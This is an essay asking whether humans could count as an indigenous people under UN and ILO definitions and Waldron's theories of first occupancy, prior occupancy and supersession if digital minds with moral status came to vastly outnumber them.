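# Would Humans Count as Indigenous in a World of Digital Minds?

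## The definition of indigenous peoples and the case to be tested

Indigenous peoples are, roughly, groups whose ancestors lived in a territory before invaders, colonists or a modern state took control of it, and who have kept their own culture and institutions. Examples include the Sami of northern Europe and the Māori of New Zealand. The United Nations' *State of the World's Indigenous Peoples* puts the total at more than 370 million people in some 90 countries. Over the past half-century, international law has given indigenous peoples particular rights, above all rights over land and self-government.

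Lawyers and diplomats wrote these rules for cases in which both sides were human. Suppose that humans create minds that run on computer hardware, that these minds matter morally as people do, and that they multiply until humans are a small minority on the planet where their species evolved. Humans would have been there first. They would have their own laws and customs, and reason to worry about keeping their land and a say in government. Nobody seems to have argued through in print whether this would make them an indigenous people. An answer has to draw on legal and philosophical texts written for other purposes, and any application of them to humanity as a whole is an inference.

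### How the UN came to study the question

Indigenous leaders sought an international hearing before the UN existed. In 1923 Deskaheh, a Cayuga chief, travelled to Geneva to plead the cause of the Six Nations of the Iroquois before the League of Nations. He waited a year and went home without being heard. The UN's founding texts do not mention indigenous populations, and in 1948 Bolivia proposed a sub-commission to study their social problems. According to Martínez Cobo's *Study of the Problem of Discrimination against Indigenous Populations* (1987), the proposal was reduced to a resolution on assistance and study, and the only practical measures that followed aimed to stop people in Bolivia and Peru from chewing coca leaf.

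Matters changed partly because indigenous organisations grew during the 1960s and 1970s, and partly because one chapter of a UN study of racial discrimination recommended a broader inquiry into the treatment of indigenous peoples. The Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities, a UN human rights body, took up the idea in August 1970. Its parent council gave permission in May 1971, and that August the Sub-Commission appointed José R. Martínez Cobo as Special Rapporteur, the UN's title for an investigator who reports on a single subject. *The Concept of Indigenous Peoples* (2004), a background paper by the secretariat of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, an advisory body, gives the usual launch date of 1972. Martínez Cobo's mandate was to examine discrimination and suggest measures for ending it. A definition was a means to that end, since nobody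 can enforce a group's rights without knowing which group it is.

The study took more than a decade. The Sub-Commission received chapters between 1981 and 1983 and, in 1984, the full report, which filled 24 documents and drew on information from 37 countries. Martínez Cobo found that in many countries indigenous populations were at the bottom of the social and economic scale, had worse access than others to jobs, health care and courts, and played no meaningful part in political life. He called them "one of the largest but weakest sectors of the world's population". Before it was finished, the study also helped to bring about a permanent forum of sorts, the Working Group on Indigenous Populations, which first met in 1982.

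None of the 37 countries was African. Martínez Cobo had asked every UN member for information, but the replies about Africa denied that such populations existed, said that all groups there were indigenous, or did both. He disagreed, and suggested a separate African study, "perhaps with a slightly modified working definition". So the most cited description of indigenous peoples generalises from the countries that supplied usable information, and its author expected to adjust it where the facts differed.

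### Paragraph 379, clause by clause

Martínez Cobo admitted that he was tempted to stop after setting out the evidence, without offering a definition. He went on only because his preliminary report had promised a further stage, and he called the resulting definition "purely provisional". He prefaced it with the principle that indigenous communities themselves must decide what and who is indigenous, and that no state may interfere with their power to determine their own members.

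Paragraph 379 of the report gives the definition itself in two sentences. The definition applies to "indigenous communities, peoples and nations", so the status belongs primarily to groups. An individual is indigenous by belonging to such a group, which requires both that the person identify with the group and that the group accept them.

The definition first requires historical continuity with "pre-invasion and pre-colonial societies that developed on their territories". The next paragraph lists what can establish this continuity: occupation of at least part of the ancestral land, common ancestry with the original occupants, language, residence in certain regions, culture in general or in particular forms such as religion, dress and livelihood, or "other relevant factors". Any one of these is enough if it has continued for an extended period into the present. The condition therefore accepts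 many kinds of link, but is fairly strict in requiring that the earlier society predate an invasion or a colony.

The next criterion is distinctiveness, which requires that members of the group "consider themselves distinct from other sectors of the societies now prevailing" in the territory. It concerns what the group believes about itself, and it presupposes that the group is part of a larger society.

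The second sentence of the definition begins with the condition that indigenous peoples "form at present non-dominant sectors of society". This condition is about power, and the definition sets no limit on a group's size, so a majority could meet the condition.

Last, the group must be "determined to preserve, develop and transmit to future generations" its ancestral territories and ethnic identity as the basis of its continued existence as a people, in accordance with its own cultural patterns, social institutions and legal systems. A population content to assimilate into neighbouring peoples would not meet this condition, even if it had ancient roots.

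No UN body has adopted this text, and it is not legally binding. But indigenous representatives meeting in Geneva endorsed the report's concept of "indigenous" in 1996, and in 2004 the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues described the text as the commonly accepted understanding of the term for practical purposes.

### A treaty and a list of factors

The *Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Convention 1989 No. 169* (1989) contains the main legally binding definition. It is a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's agency for labour standards, and binds only the states that ratify it. Article 1 covers two groups in independent countries. Tribal peoples are those whose social, cultural and economic conditions set them apart from the rest of the nation, and whose own customs, or special laws, govern their status at least in part. Indigenous peoples descend from those who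 lived in the country or region when it was conquered or colonised, or when today's state boundaries were set, and they have kept at least some of their own institutions. The treaty gives both groups the same rights.

Article 1 also makes self-identification "a fundamental criterion" for deciding which groups the treaty covers. It provides that the word "peoples" has no implications for rights under international law, which in effect let governments ratify the treaty without conceding a right of self-determination. The treaty has fewer conditions than paragraph 379, with no requirement that a group be non-dominant and none about passing on ancestral territory. The reference to state boundaries widens the definition further, because a group can qualify even if no overseas power ever colonised it.

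The third text comes from Erica-Irene Daes, who chaired the Working Group on Indigenous Populations. Daes (1996), in *Standard-Setting Activities*, concluded that no precise definition could work in the same way in every region of the world. In its place she listed four factors that international organisations and legal experts had treated as relevant:

- priority in time in the occupation and use of a specific territory;
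- the voluntary perpetuation of a distinct culture, which may include language, religion, ways of producing things, laws and institutions;
- self-identification, together with recognition by other groups or by state authorities as a distinct collectivity;
- an experience of subjugation, marginalisation, dispossession, exclusion or discrimination, "whether or not these conditions persist".

She insisted that these factors do not amount to a definition. They may be present to a greater or lesser degree in different places, and they guide a judgement about a particular group without settling it. Two of them differ from Martínez Cobo's criteria in ways that bear on whether humanity would qualify. One adds recognition by outsiders, and the other replaces a present lack of power with an experience of subjugation, past or present.

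Daes also argued that the core of paragraph 379 combined two elements from a 1957 ILO treaty, distinctiveness and a history of colonisation. Martínez Cobo had added non-dominance, a continuing relationship with ancestral land, and the idea that the group's separateness should be its own choice. She thought his phrasing made these additions neither necessary nor sufficient.

The grammar partly supports Daes. Only the first sentence has the form of a definition ("are those which"), and it contains continuity and distinctiveness; the second reads more like a description of the peoples it defines. But the second sentence is just as categorical as the first, and Martínez Cobo applied his "one or more" only to the factors that make up continuity. On her reading, humanity could fall short on an added element and still have a claim, whereas if paragraph 379 is a checklist, failing any one element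 would defeat the claim.

### No definition in 2007, and a narrower view since

Governments and indigenous representatives argued for years over whether the UN should adopt a definition of indigenous peoples. Bangladesh and India wanted one. So did some indigenous delegates from Asia, who feared that without one their governments would go on denying that they existed. Most indigenous organisations refused because states could use a definition to exclude people. Ribot Hatano, a member of the Working Group, asked how these organisations had counted the 300 million indigenous people they kept citing if they had no definition. The Working Group stopped trying to agree on one in 1997.

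The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, does not define indigenous peoples. Under Article 33, they have the right to decide their own identity and membership according to their customs.

A group does not become indigenous merely by calling itself so, according to Albert Barume, the current Special Rapporteur. In *Recognition of Indigenous Peoples*, a report to the UN Human Rights Council, Barume (2025) describes the term "indigenous" as a demand for redress by distinct peoples who lost ancestral land and culture through particular injustices rooted in racial discrimination. The term is not confined to first inhabitants or victims of colonisation. In Africa, for instance, it mainly covers hunter-gatherers and herders whose neighbours and governments regard their way of life as backward. To identify such peoples, Barume combines self-identification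 with an objective criterion, the historical injustices they suffered and continue to suffer. He adds that this remedial body of law "cannot be meaningfully applied" to groups that have not suffered the same or similar violations, and that courts and other state institutions should deal with false claimants.

Barume was writing about "local communities", a looser category that environmental treaties often group with indigenous peoples, and not about humanity. But his criterion is a serious obstacle to counting humans as indigenous. Humans whom a digital majority had so far treated decently would not meet it until they suffered an injustice of the required kind.

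His view is an expert's interpretation, and states remain free to disagree with it. The UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights and Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a revised draft resolution of 6 October, uses mild language about the report, taking note of it and encouraging states to consider its recommendations. The draft's passages on artificial intelligence treat it as a technology that affects indigenous peoples and that they should have a part in developing. Earlier that year, the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) observed that some countries had not discussed self-identification in any meaningful way.

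The emphasis on past injustice has not weakened since. In his April 2026 address to the Permanent Forum, *Statement by the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous Peoples*, Barume (2026) set out three cumulative steps for states. A state should acknowledge the historical injustices faced by self-identifying indigenous peoples in its territory, then write their rights into its constitution or laws, and then register these peoples so that officials do not confuse them with minorities, peasants or the poor. He also reported that many countries were retreating from established standards for immediate political and economic benefit.

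### What the status brings

Recognition matters because of the rights that come with it. The broadest is self-determination, the right of a people to determine its political status freely and to pursue its own economic, social and cultural development. Barume derives most of the other rights from it. The second is the right to own, use, develop and control traditional lands and resources, which Article 26 of the 2007 Declaration recognises and obliges states to protect in law, according to a 2025 United Nations report on indigenous economies. The third is free, prior and informed consent. Before a government permits a project that would interfere with a people's culturally significant livelihood, such as a mine, it must give them the facts and obtain their agreement without pressure. Barume maintains that these rights exist whether or not a state recognises them, and that they restate universal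 human rights for peoples who could not enjoy them, without privileging them over anyone else. The rights are not always enforced, and three landmark African rulings, in favour of the Endorois, the Ogiek and the Batwa, remained unimplemented when he wrote.

### The case: humans outnumbered by digital minds

In this report, a digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has moral status, which means that others owe it consideration for its own sake and may not treat it merely as a tool. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask what would follow if such minds came to live alongside humans, and their answer explains why humans might seek protection.

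The argument starts with how quickly digital minds could reproduce. Software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, and producers can keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it. A new copy is also mature from the start, while a human takes nine months to be born and many years to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect that population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. They give no date, and growth would stop when some other resource ran short. Ordinary commercial demand for workers would be enough to drive this growth, without any hostility or conquest.

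The same process threatens human income. If producers keep adding digital minds until a mind's wage only just covers the cost of running it, wages fall towards that cost, which may be too little to keep a human alive. The familiar remedy for unemployment caused by AI is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone out of taxes. But digital minds with moral status would have as good a claim to it as humans. For example, if a fund could pay every human $20,000 a year, it could pay only $2,000 each once nine digital minds per human shared it equally, and $200 each once there were ninety-nine.

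Dividing the money by need would not protect humans either, because digital minds may be much cheaper to support. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy which sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 months of digital life or one month of human life, which in a shortage is a strong argument for giving it to the digital minds. They call such a being a super-beneficiary, "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from everyone else's sacrifices that utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise total well-being, seems to require us to give it everything.

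Low running costs are only one of the nine routes to super-beneficiary status that they describe. A digital mind might also run thousands of times faster than a brain, and so have thousands of years of experience in one year, or feel pleasures more intense than any human can. Some of these routes count only on particular theories of what makes a life go well, but low running costs count on almost any theory that grants digital minds moral status. The pressure on human resources therefore does not depend on digital minds feeling unusually intense pleasure.

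Shulman and Bostrom observe that, on democratic principles, an enormous supermajority of digital minds would be entitled to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights. Humans could then lose their savings and land by lawful votes. This part of the argument requires only that there are a great many digital minds and that each has a vote, so it applies even if none of them are super-beneficiaries.

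Humans could respond by claiming a privilege for their own kind. Shulman and Bostrom, who favour a compromise over resources, warn that people have defended the oppression of other humans on similar grounds. This raises the question of whether favouring humans over minds of equal standing would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Indigenous status is appealing here because indigenous peoples base their claims to land and self-government on history and a wish to continue as a people, not on being better than their neighbours or mattering more. A group can press such claims against newcomers it regards as fully its equals. The step from Shulman and Bostrom's paper to this body of law is an inference.

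The case rests on several assumptions, the first of which is that digital minds have moral status at least equal to that of humans. Without moral status, they would be property or equipment, and their number would matter no more than the number of cars. Philosophers and AI developers disagree about whether any current AI system has any moral status, but the case does not depend on the answer because it concerns minds that people may build later. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, note that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness, and allow that digital minds might already exist to a very limited extent.

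It also assumes that humans, or minds that humans made, create the newcomers on Earth. The newcomers are assumed to live under the same governments as humans, to have a claim to take part in them, and to count as separate persons. The last assumption is questionable because Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new individual or another instance of the same one. They also expect commercial pressure to lead to older minds being rapidly erased and replaced with better ones. A census of such a population would therefore involve philosophical decisions about which minds count as separate persons.

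Finally, the case specifies the numbers but not who holds power. Humans might be one in a hundred and still own the data centres, write the constitution and command the police, or the majority might be able to vote away everything they have.

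## Historical continuity: being first and being there before

Humans outnumbered by digital minds could easily show a link with their own past. Martínez Cobo accepted any one of several links, including ancestral land, common ancestry, language and culture, and humans would presumably keep most of them. Language and culture might not set humans apart, since minds that humans built could well speak human languages and share human customs, but ancestry would.

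The link must lead back to a society that existed before an invasion or a colony. Whether minds made on Earth can be invaders, or newcomers of any kind, is a separate problem. Even if they can, it is unclear why having been there earlier should give anyone a right to anything. Martínez Cobo traced the special position of indigenous peoples to "their historical rights to their lands" and to their right to be different, but he did not explain where historical rights come from. His wording also leaves unclear whether a people must have been there first or only before the invaders. The definition refers to societies that predate an invasion, while the list of links refers to "original occupants", and a society can predate an invasion without being the original one.

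### Two principles

In a lecture in Wellington, *Indigeneity? First Peoples and Last Occupancy* (2003), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes two senses in which people use the word "indigenous". One refers to the descendants of a land's first human inhabitants, the other to the descendants of whoever lived there when European colonisers arrived. The World Council of Indigenous Peoples used the first sense in 1975 and the second in 1984. The difference hardly seems to matter in New Zealand, because the Māori fit both. It matters a great deal in India, where a search for the first inhabitants leads back past the Mughal empire and the Indus civilisation to Palaeolithic settlers, while the society the British found in the eighteenth century contained many claims established by successive rulers.

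Each sense has its own moral principle. Under first occupancy, whoever takes possession of unoccupied land gains a special right to it, because nobody else lost anything when they took it. Anyone who comes later would have to disturb an existing holder, and so needs that holder's consent. The land can then change hands by sale or cession, and a present title is valid if the first acquisition and every later transfer were valid. Robert Nozick, whose utility monster underlies the idea of the super-beneficiary, built a theory of property on this pattern.

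Prior occupancy is a conservative principle. It requires newcomers to respect the order they find, however it arose, because people need stability, security and peace. If a settler in 1840 suspected, even correctly, that a Māori chief held his land by conquest, that would not have justified taking it under prior occupancy. But Waldron accepts that a practice such as slavery calls for redress however long it has existed.

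He complains that advocates of indigenous rights shift from one principle to the other, though each has a drawback. First occupancy could justify giving land back, but only to people whose own title does not rest on violence. Prior occupancy does not require anyone to investigate past violence, but it also protects the settlers' descendants once their society has become the established one. Humanity would have to choose between the same two principles.

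### Was humanity first?

Taken literally, a claim of first occupancy depends on who took what from whom. The Polynesian seafarers who settled New Zealand arrived in separate groups, which grew into tribes with their own territories. These tribes often fought wars of conquest against one another and did not think of themselves as one people. A tribe that won its land in war cannot claim that land as a first occupant. Waldron argues that treating the Māori as a single people only glosses over this dispossession, and that first occupancy gets its moral force from the absence of dispossession.

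Māori tribes took land from one another in New Zealand over a thousand years, and humans have done the same across the inhabited world for much longer. Someone might reply that conquests among humans are of no concern to outsiders. The New Zealand jurist F. M. Brookfield made a similar suggestion about the Māori tribes. He argued that they formed a "miniature international society" whose customs recognised conquest, so a defeated tribe experienced its defeat as less of an intrusion than an attack from outside would have been. Waldron is willing to grant the custom but denies that it turns a war into a peaceful settlement of empty land.

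Even if Brookfield is right about the tribes, his suggestion would not apply to humanity as a whole. In 1835 members of the Ngāti Mutunga tribe invaded the Chatham Islands, several hundred miles east of New Zealand, and killed or enslaved the Moriori, who had lived there in isolation for centuries. Brookfield held that the Moriori were not part of the tribes' shared society. Many of the largest conquests in human history were also between peoples that shared no customs and, in some cases, had not known that the other existed.

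A defender of the human claim could argue more narrowly that digital minds have no standing to complain about the Norman Conquest, since it took nothing from them or from anyone they descend from. Against digital minds, it would be enough that humans of some sort were here already. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the principle to prior occupancy, regardless of how humans got here. It also disadvantages some humans, because if the title belongs to humanity as a whole, the Sami and the Māori have to pool their claims with those of the states that took their land.

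Humanity as a whole may also have displaced earlier inhabitants of some regions. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia long before modern humans spread there. They died out around 40,000 years ago, after the two groups had met, and researchers still disagree about how much modern humans contributed to their extinction.

### The animals that were already there

Waldron defines the first-inhabitant sense in terms of the first *human* inhabitants. That restriction is harmless when both sides of a dispute are human, but it needs a defence when one side consists of digital minds, because other animals occupied every part of the Earth's land before humans did.

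In *Zoopolis* (2011), the philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that communities of wild animals are sovereign over their habitats, much as nations are over their territories. On their view, people who clear a forest as if it were empty repeat the mistake of colonists who treated inhabited countries as nobody's land. They would mainly stop human settlement from spreading, without asking humans to leave places they have already settled. In *Animal Property Rights* (2015), John Hadley proposes something closer to private law. Wild animals would have property rights in the territory they live on, and a human guardian would negotiate for them when a landowner wanted to build there. Neither theory depends on the animals having come first, but both imply that humans did not move into a vacant world.

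The obvious answer, that animals use land without owning it, is difficult to state in a way that excludes deer and includes every human society. Waldron understands occupancy broadly enough to cover hunting, gathering and almost any other use. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, had a narrower test that required people to cultivate land before they could own it. His test would exclude animals, but he also used it to conclude that the hunters and gatherers of North America had no title to the land they lived on. Courts later reasoned in a similar way. Sanderson (2011), in *Against Supersession*, recalls the lawyer Felix Cohen's observation that judges about to reject an Indian land claim tended to describe Indians as "roaming" or "roving", words people ordinarily use for buffalo and wolves.

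Having rules about land would be a better test of ownership than ploughing it. Douglas Sanderson, a legal scholar and member of the Opaskwayak Cree Nation, points out that the Gitksan and Witsuwit'en of British Columbia have lands with precise boundaries, formal rules about trespass, and arrangements between clans for sharing resources. If owning land means following and enforcing such rules, human hunters and gatherers can be owners, but animals, as far as anyone knows, cannot. Humanity would then be the first owner of the Earth, though not its first inhabitant. But humans would be choosing the test that favours them. A digital majority with far more elaborate institutions might one day decide that human property law was only a kind of territorial behaviour.

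### Enough, and as good

Even if humans could establish, despite all this, that they took an empty planet in peace, it would not follow that they could keep it. Locke argued that enclosing land harms no one as long as "enough, and as good" is left for others, a condition philosophers call the Lockean proviso. Waldron points out that dispossession is only one way to treat people unjustly over land. Others are taking so much that later arrivals have nothing to occupy and refusing to adjust when the population grows. In 2003 he knew of no property theorist who still defended first occupancy without some version of the proviso, and very few who denied that the proviso could call an old holding into question when circumstances changed.

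Digital minds would be an unusually hard test of this condition. On Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical figures, an energy supply that supports 1,000 humans could support 120,000 digital minds. For someone who wants to maximise total well-being, that may be reason enough to give the energy to the digital minds. But the proviso concerns whether others have enough, and it gives them no claim merely because they would make better use of what the first occupant holds. If there is plenty of energy elsewhere, the 1,000 humans can keep theirs.

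The low energy use of digital minds even helps the humans at first. With nine digital minds for every human, the whole digital population needs only 7.5 per cent as much energy as the human one, and with ninety-nine it needs 82.5 per cent. But at 12,000 per human it needs a hundred times as much, and since software can be copied for as long as there is hardware to run it, no fixed reserve stays large enough. Once there is a real shortage, the digital minds' low energy use works against the humans, because small sacrifices by them would do so much good. If the 1,000 humans gave up one per cent of their energy, that would be enough to run 1,200 digital minds.

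It seems unfair that a population could defeat a prior claim simply by multiplying until it ran short of resources. A comparison by Shulman and Bostrom supports this reaction. They write that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably restrict how fast people could reproduce. Someone who makes copies they cannot support has a weak complaint against those who hold the energy, but the copies have a stronger one because they did not choose to exist. The proviso therefore gives humans a reason to limit copying in advance, but little reason to let existing minds perish.

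A claim to the whole Earth would therefore fail the proviso, while a smaller claim might survive it. Shulman and Bostrom consider a division in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. They think this could be more than 90 per cent as desirable for ordinary humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. A first occupant who kept only 0.01 per cent would leave "enough, and as good" on almost any reading, at least until the rest was full.

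### Prior occupancy before and after a displacement

None of these problems about origins affects prior occupancy, which protects an existing order whatever its history. The principle would cover humans because they have working governments, laws and titles to land when the digital minds arrive, even though England changed hands by conquest and wolves lived there before people did. Waldron accepts the principle for this purpose and thinks that colonists violated it in the nineteenth century. By the same reasoning, a digital population, or a company acting for one, would violate it by seizing inhabited land to build data centres.

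Prior occupancy would be less help against a gradual loss than against an invasion. As Waldron describes it, the principle entitles an existing order to be left undisturbed or to develop "according to its own dynamic". Suppose nobody seizes anything, but wages fall to the cost of running a digital mind, and humans sell their houses and fields, one at a time, to buyers who can pay more. Each sale follows human property law and has the owner's consent, so it is hard to say what order the buyers have disturbed. Yet the future that Shulman and Bostrom describe is closer to this than to an invasion.

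After a displacement, the principle of prior occupancy can also come to protect the newcomers. Waldron argues that when one group complains that another broke its settled pattern of landholding, whether the land should go back depends partly on whether the second group has since established a settled pattern of its own. On this argument, New Zealand society in 2002 deserved the protection that the Māori order had deserved in 1840, when Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. There may be good reasons to reform that society, but under prior occupancy they must concern the present. Humans who lost their land to digital minds could still truthfully say that this was wrong, even after the principle that made it wrong had come to protect the minds living there.

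### Changed circumstances

Waldron has a second and better-known argument against returning land, which he calls the supersession thesis. A holding that began in injustice can become just if circumstances change enough. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) illustrates this with a story about several groups living on a plain, each with its own waterhole. One group, out of greed, forces its neighbours to share theirs, which is plainly unjust. Then every other waterhole dries up. The intruders are now entitled to share the remaining one, because they would die without it and its owners would have had to share it with them even without the intrusion.

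In another version, the intruders are stranded only because of what they did. If they had stayed at home, they could have walked to a waterhole further west. Waldron asks what should happen to their infant children, who would die on the way. The children did nothing wrong, so their need counts, even though the injustice put them there. He believes something similar has happened in New Zealand, which has about twenty times as many people as in 1840. Most of them have no other country that would take them in.

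It is uncomfortably easy to apply the thesis to digital minds. Imagine that a company illegally takes over a human town's power station and uses it to run digital minds. Within a week it has made a million of them. Population growth on this scale took New Zealand several generations. These minds are in the same position as the infants at the waterhole, because none of them took part in the seizure and all of them depend on the power.

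Waldron's supersession argument applies only to newcomers who have nowhere else to go, and digital minds, unlike human settlers, would be easy to move. Waldron relies on the lack of an alternative when he discusses Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, which he regards as unjust. The settlers live within a day's walk of a state that would let them return, so they are not stranded as the descendants of New Zealand's colonists are. A digital mind could leave the town's power station quickly, or wait in storage for a place elsewhere if being paused did it no harm. Supersession would therefore depend on whether there was spare hardware anywhere, and there would be none if copying continued until all the hardware was full.

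Critics object that the thesis rewards wrongdoers who manage to keep what they took. Waldron replies that it doesn't permit anyone to commit an injustice or justify leaving a recent one in place. He argues that people should prevent injustice or, if they fail, reverse it immediately, and that the risk of it becoming irreversible makes this more urgent. If digital minds could multiply in days, humans might have less time to reverse an injustice than courts and parliaments usually need to act.

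### Whose time counts?

Waldron gives no number for how long an order, digital or otherwise, must last before prior occupancy protects it. He says only that the principle may not protect the new holders if the dispossession is recent, and that a century or two is a different matter. His own example spans 162 years, from 1840 to 2002. A digital mind running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would live through 162 years in about 59 days. Shulman and Bostrom think speeds thousands of times faster than a human brain are likely and speeds millions of times faster are possible. At a million times human speed, the same period would take 85 minutes.

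There is a serious case for counting time as the digital minds experience it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that how much well-being someone gains from a longer life should be measured in subjective time. If settled expectations matter because people have built their lives around them, then a mind that has spent 162 subjective years in a place has as much invested there as any human family. A digital society could have had many generations in those 59 days, and its youngest members would know the seizure only as ancient history.

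On Waldron's account, the passage of time matters only because of the changes that usually accompany it, so it would be a mistake to look for the correct clock. The occupants come to rely on what they have. The former owners make other plans, and their attachment fades. Evidence about the original titles disappears, or it becomes clear that the owners never bothered to defend them. In human disputes these changes happen at roughly the same pace, so it does little harm to speak simply of time.

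When the occupants are digital minds and the owners are human, the occupants' reliance on the land grows much faster than the owners' attachment fades. After 59 days, a farmer driven off her land might not have missed a harvest. No one could say she had neglected her claim, since she would have had little time to pursue it. If the records are digital, the evidence might not decay at all. Waldron's argument from attachment combines the growth of one side's connection with the decline of the other's, and here only the growth has taken place.

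It seems sensible to judge each side's interests by that side's own time, though this is an inference from arguments about humans. After 59 days, the digital minds could argue that eviction would wreck lives they had long been leading, but not that the humans had moved on. Any deadline for the humans to sue would have to run on human time, since its purpose is to give owners a fair chance to object.

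Expectations also have to be legitimate. *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, the introduction to a collection of essays, summarises a paper by the philosopher Daniel Loewe, who argues that the legitimate expectations of present-day citizens should take precedence over historical claims to the return of territory. An occupant whose victims are still protesting in court two months after the seizure can hardly claim that her expectations are legitimate, however many subjective years she has spent forming them.

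Christie's *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals* quotes a caveat from Waldron's original 1992 paper that supersession is only a possibility and depends on which circumstances people treat as morally significant. If a digital majority decided which circumstances mattered, it could also decide how soon human claims were superseded.

### Does the old title survive?

Sanderson rejects the whole approach. He thinks Waldron is wrong to treat the injustices done to indigenous peoples as only historic, when they also continue today. He does not deny that circumstances have changed, but he argues that a society has to deal with its injustices in those changed circumstances, even if that means difficult choices and probably some sacrifice.

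Sanderson also denies that a title weakens because its holder is absent. He cites the common law rule that someone who finds a lost object may keep it against everyone except a person with an earlier title, which shows that absence alone does not end an owner's rights. The rule would suit humanity well because it depends on which of two claimants has the older title. Humans would have to prove only that they held the land before the digital minds did, not that they were the first inhabitants of anywhere or that their ancestors had behaved well. However, many common law systems also let a long-standing occupant of land defeat the earlier owner if the owner fails to sue in time, which brings back the question of whose time counts.

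Sanderson also considers what newcomers gain when an injustice has been superseded. He cites the philosopher Cara Nine, who argues that need can give them at most a right to live in a territory, not political authority over it. In Waldron's story, the thirsty intruders may drink from the waterhole, but it does not follow that they may govern it. On this view, a million digital minds stranded in a town's power station would have a claim to electricity, but that would not entitle them to run the town, even if they outnumbered its residents.

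Even if the land is permanently lost, its former holders may still be owed redress for the wrong. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, argues that changed circumstances can defeat a claim to the return of something without defeating a claim to reparation for its taking. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, reaches a similar result by basing redress on the wrong itself rather than the resulting injury. Waldron had already conceded that apologies and at least symbolic compensation might be due. Such redress would have some value for humans who had lost most of their territory, though an apology would not give them a place to live.

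### Claims that do not depend on priority

Some philosophers base rights to land on the lives people have built there rather than on who arrived first. In *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), Anna Stilz argues that people's plans are tied to places. A person's job, friends, religious community and familiar landscape are usually all in one area, so removing her from it destroys much of the life she has made. Stilz concludes that she has a right to keep living there, provided she did not gain her place wrongfully and others have a fair share of space. Margaret Moore's *A Political Theory of Territory* (2015) defends a similar right of residence for individuals and adds rights for groups. A group whose shared identity and way of life are tied to an area has a right to occupy it, and a people with a history of political cooperation may also have a right to govern itself there.

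These theories avoid most of the trouble with first occupancy. A family in London has a right to stay because its life is there, regardless of who held the land in 1066. The theories also explain why removing people from their land is worse than taking money of equal value from them. In another of the papers that *Legacies of Historical Injustice* introduces, Moore and Michael Luoma argue that historical injustice over territory is in some way unique.

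On this view, humans might have a stronger claim to particular places than digital minds do, without having a higher moral status, because a human life is harder to move. A mind that can run equally well on hardware in Norway or Chile, and whose friends and work are online, loses little when its servers move, so it has a weaker claim to stay on any one piece of land. But a digital mind that had worked for subjective centuries through a robot body in one valley could be as attached to that valley as a farmer there, and Stilz's reasoning would then protect both.

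The right also covers less than a claim of first occupancy would. It belongs to the people of particular towns, valleys and coasts, or to the peoples they form, and it lets them stay and perhaps govern themselves there. It does not give humanity the Antarctic, the deep ocean or the sunlight on empty desert, where no one's life would be disrupted and where digital minds might find most of the energy they need.

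## Newcomers who are created, not arriving from elsewhere

Martínez Cobo's definition refers to a society that existed before an invasion or a colony. People build the digital minds in this case in data centres that people own, so the minds neither invade nor arrive from elsewhere. If a people can be indigenous only in relation to outsiders who came later, humans may not count as indigenous in relation to these minds.

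### Born in a place or come to it

The word "indigenous" comes from the Latin *indigenae*, people born in a place. Daes begins her history of the concept by contrasting this word with *advenae*, people who came from elsewhere. By this test, a mind that engineers first switch on in Iceland is native to Iceland. Waldron, who traces the word further back to roots meaning "within" and "to beget", remarks that human peoples did not spring from the ground they claim. Humans have been migrating since they emerged in Africa. If etymology settled the matter, the digital mind would be more native to Iceland than the Icelanders, whose ancestors came by ship in the ninth century.

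Daes thought that the European words for "indigenous" all shared the idea of priority in time. That fits the French *autochtone* and the German *Ursprung*, which suggest a group that was there first, but it fits the Latin less well. A baby born in ancient Rome was a native from her first day, while a Greek merchant who had lived there for forty years was still an incomer. Digital minds could likewise be as native as humans, even if humans were there first.

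Being born somewhere does not make a group an indigenous people. As the advocacy group Cultural Survival points out, most people in the world are "indigenous" to their countries in that sense, but indigenous peoples also claim that they were there first and are still there. Native birth doesn't protect anyone from an indigenous claim either. A New Zealander of British descent whose family has lived in Wellington for five generations is native by birth, but this does not weaken Māori claims against the state her ancestors founded. Her family did, however, come to New Zealand from elsewhere. A digital mind has no such arrival in its history, because programmers created it using chips and a great deal of human writing.

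### Must an invader come from outside?

Martínez Cobo's preliminary report of 1972 used an earlier working definition, reprinted in Daes (1995), *Criteria which might be applied when considering the concept of indigenous peoples*. It required that people of a different culture or ethnic origin had "arrived there from other parts of the world" and reduced the inhabitants to a non-dominant or colonial condition "by conquest, settlement or other means". "Other means" could well cover outnumbering people or outbidding them for land, but digital minds would still not have arrived from elsewhere. Martínez Cobo made an exception for isolated groups that nobody had conquered, but even then one of his reasons was that their ancestors were in the country when others arrived. His final definition omits the phrase about other parts of the world but refers to invasion and colonisation, which both ordinarily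 imply outsiders.

Governments have disagreed about how far the outsiders must have come. At a UN meeting in 1995, some delegations argued that the concept of indigenous peoples applied only where settlers from overseas had dispossessed the original inhabitants, which largely confined it to the Americas and Oceania. Daes replied that this drew an unjustified line between "long-distance aggression and short-distance aggression", and that no one could say where to draw it. She also denied that neighbours share values just because they live close together.

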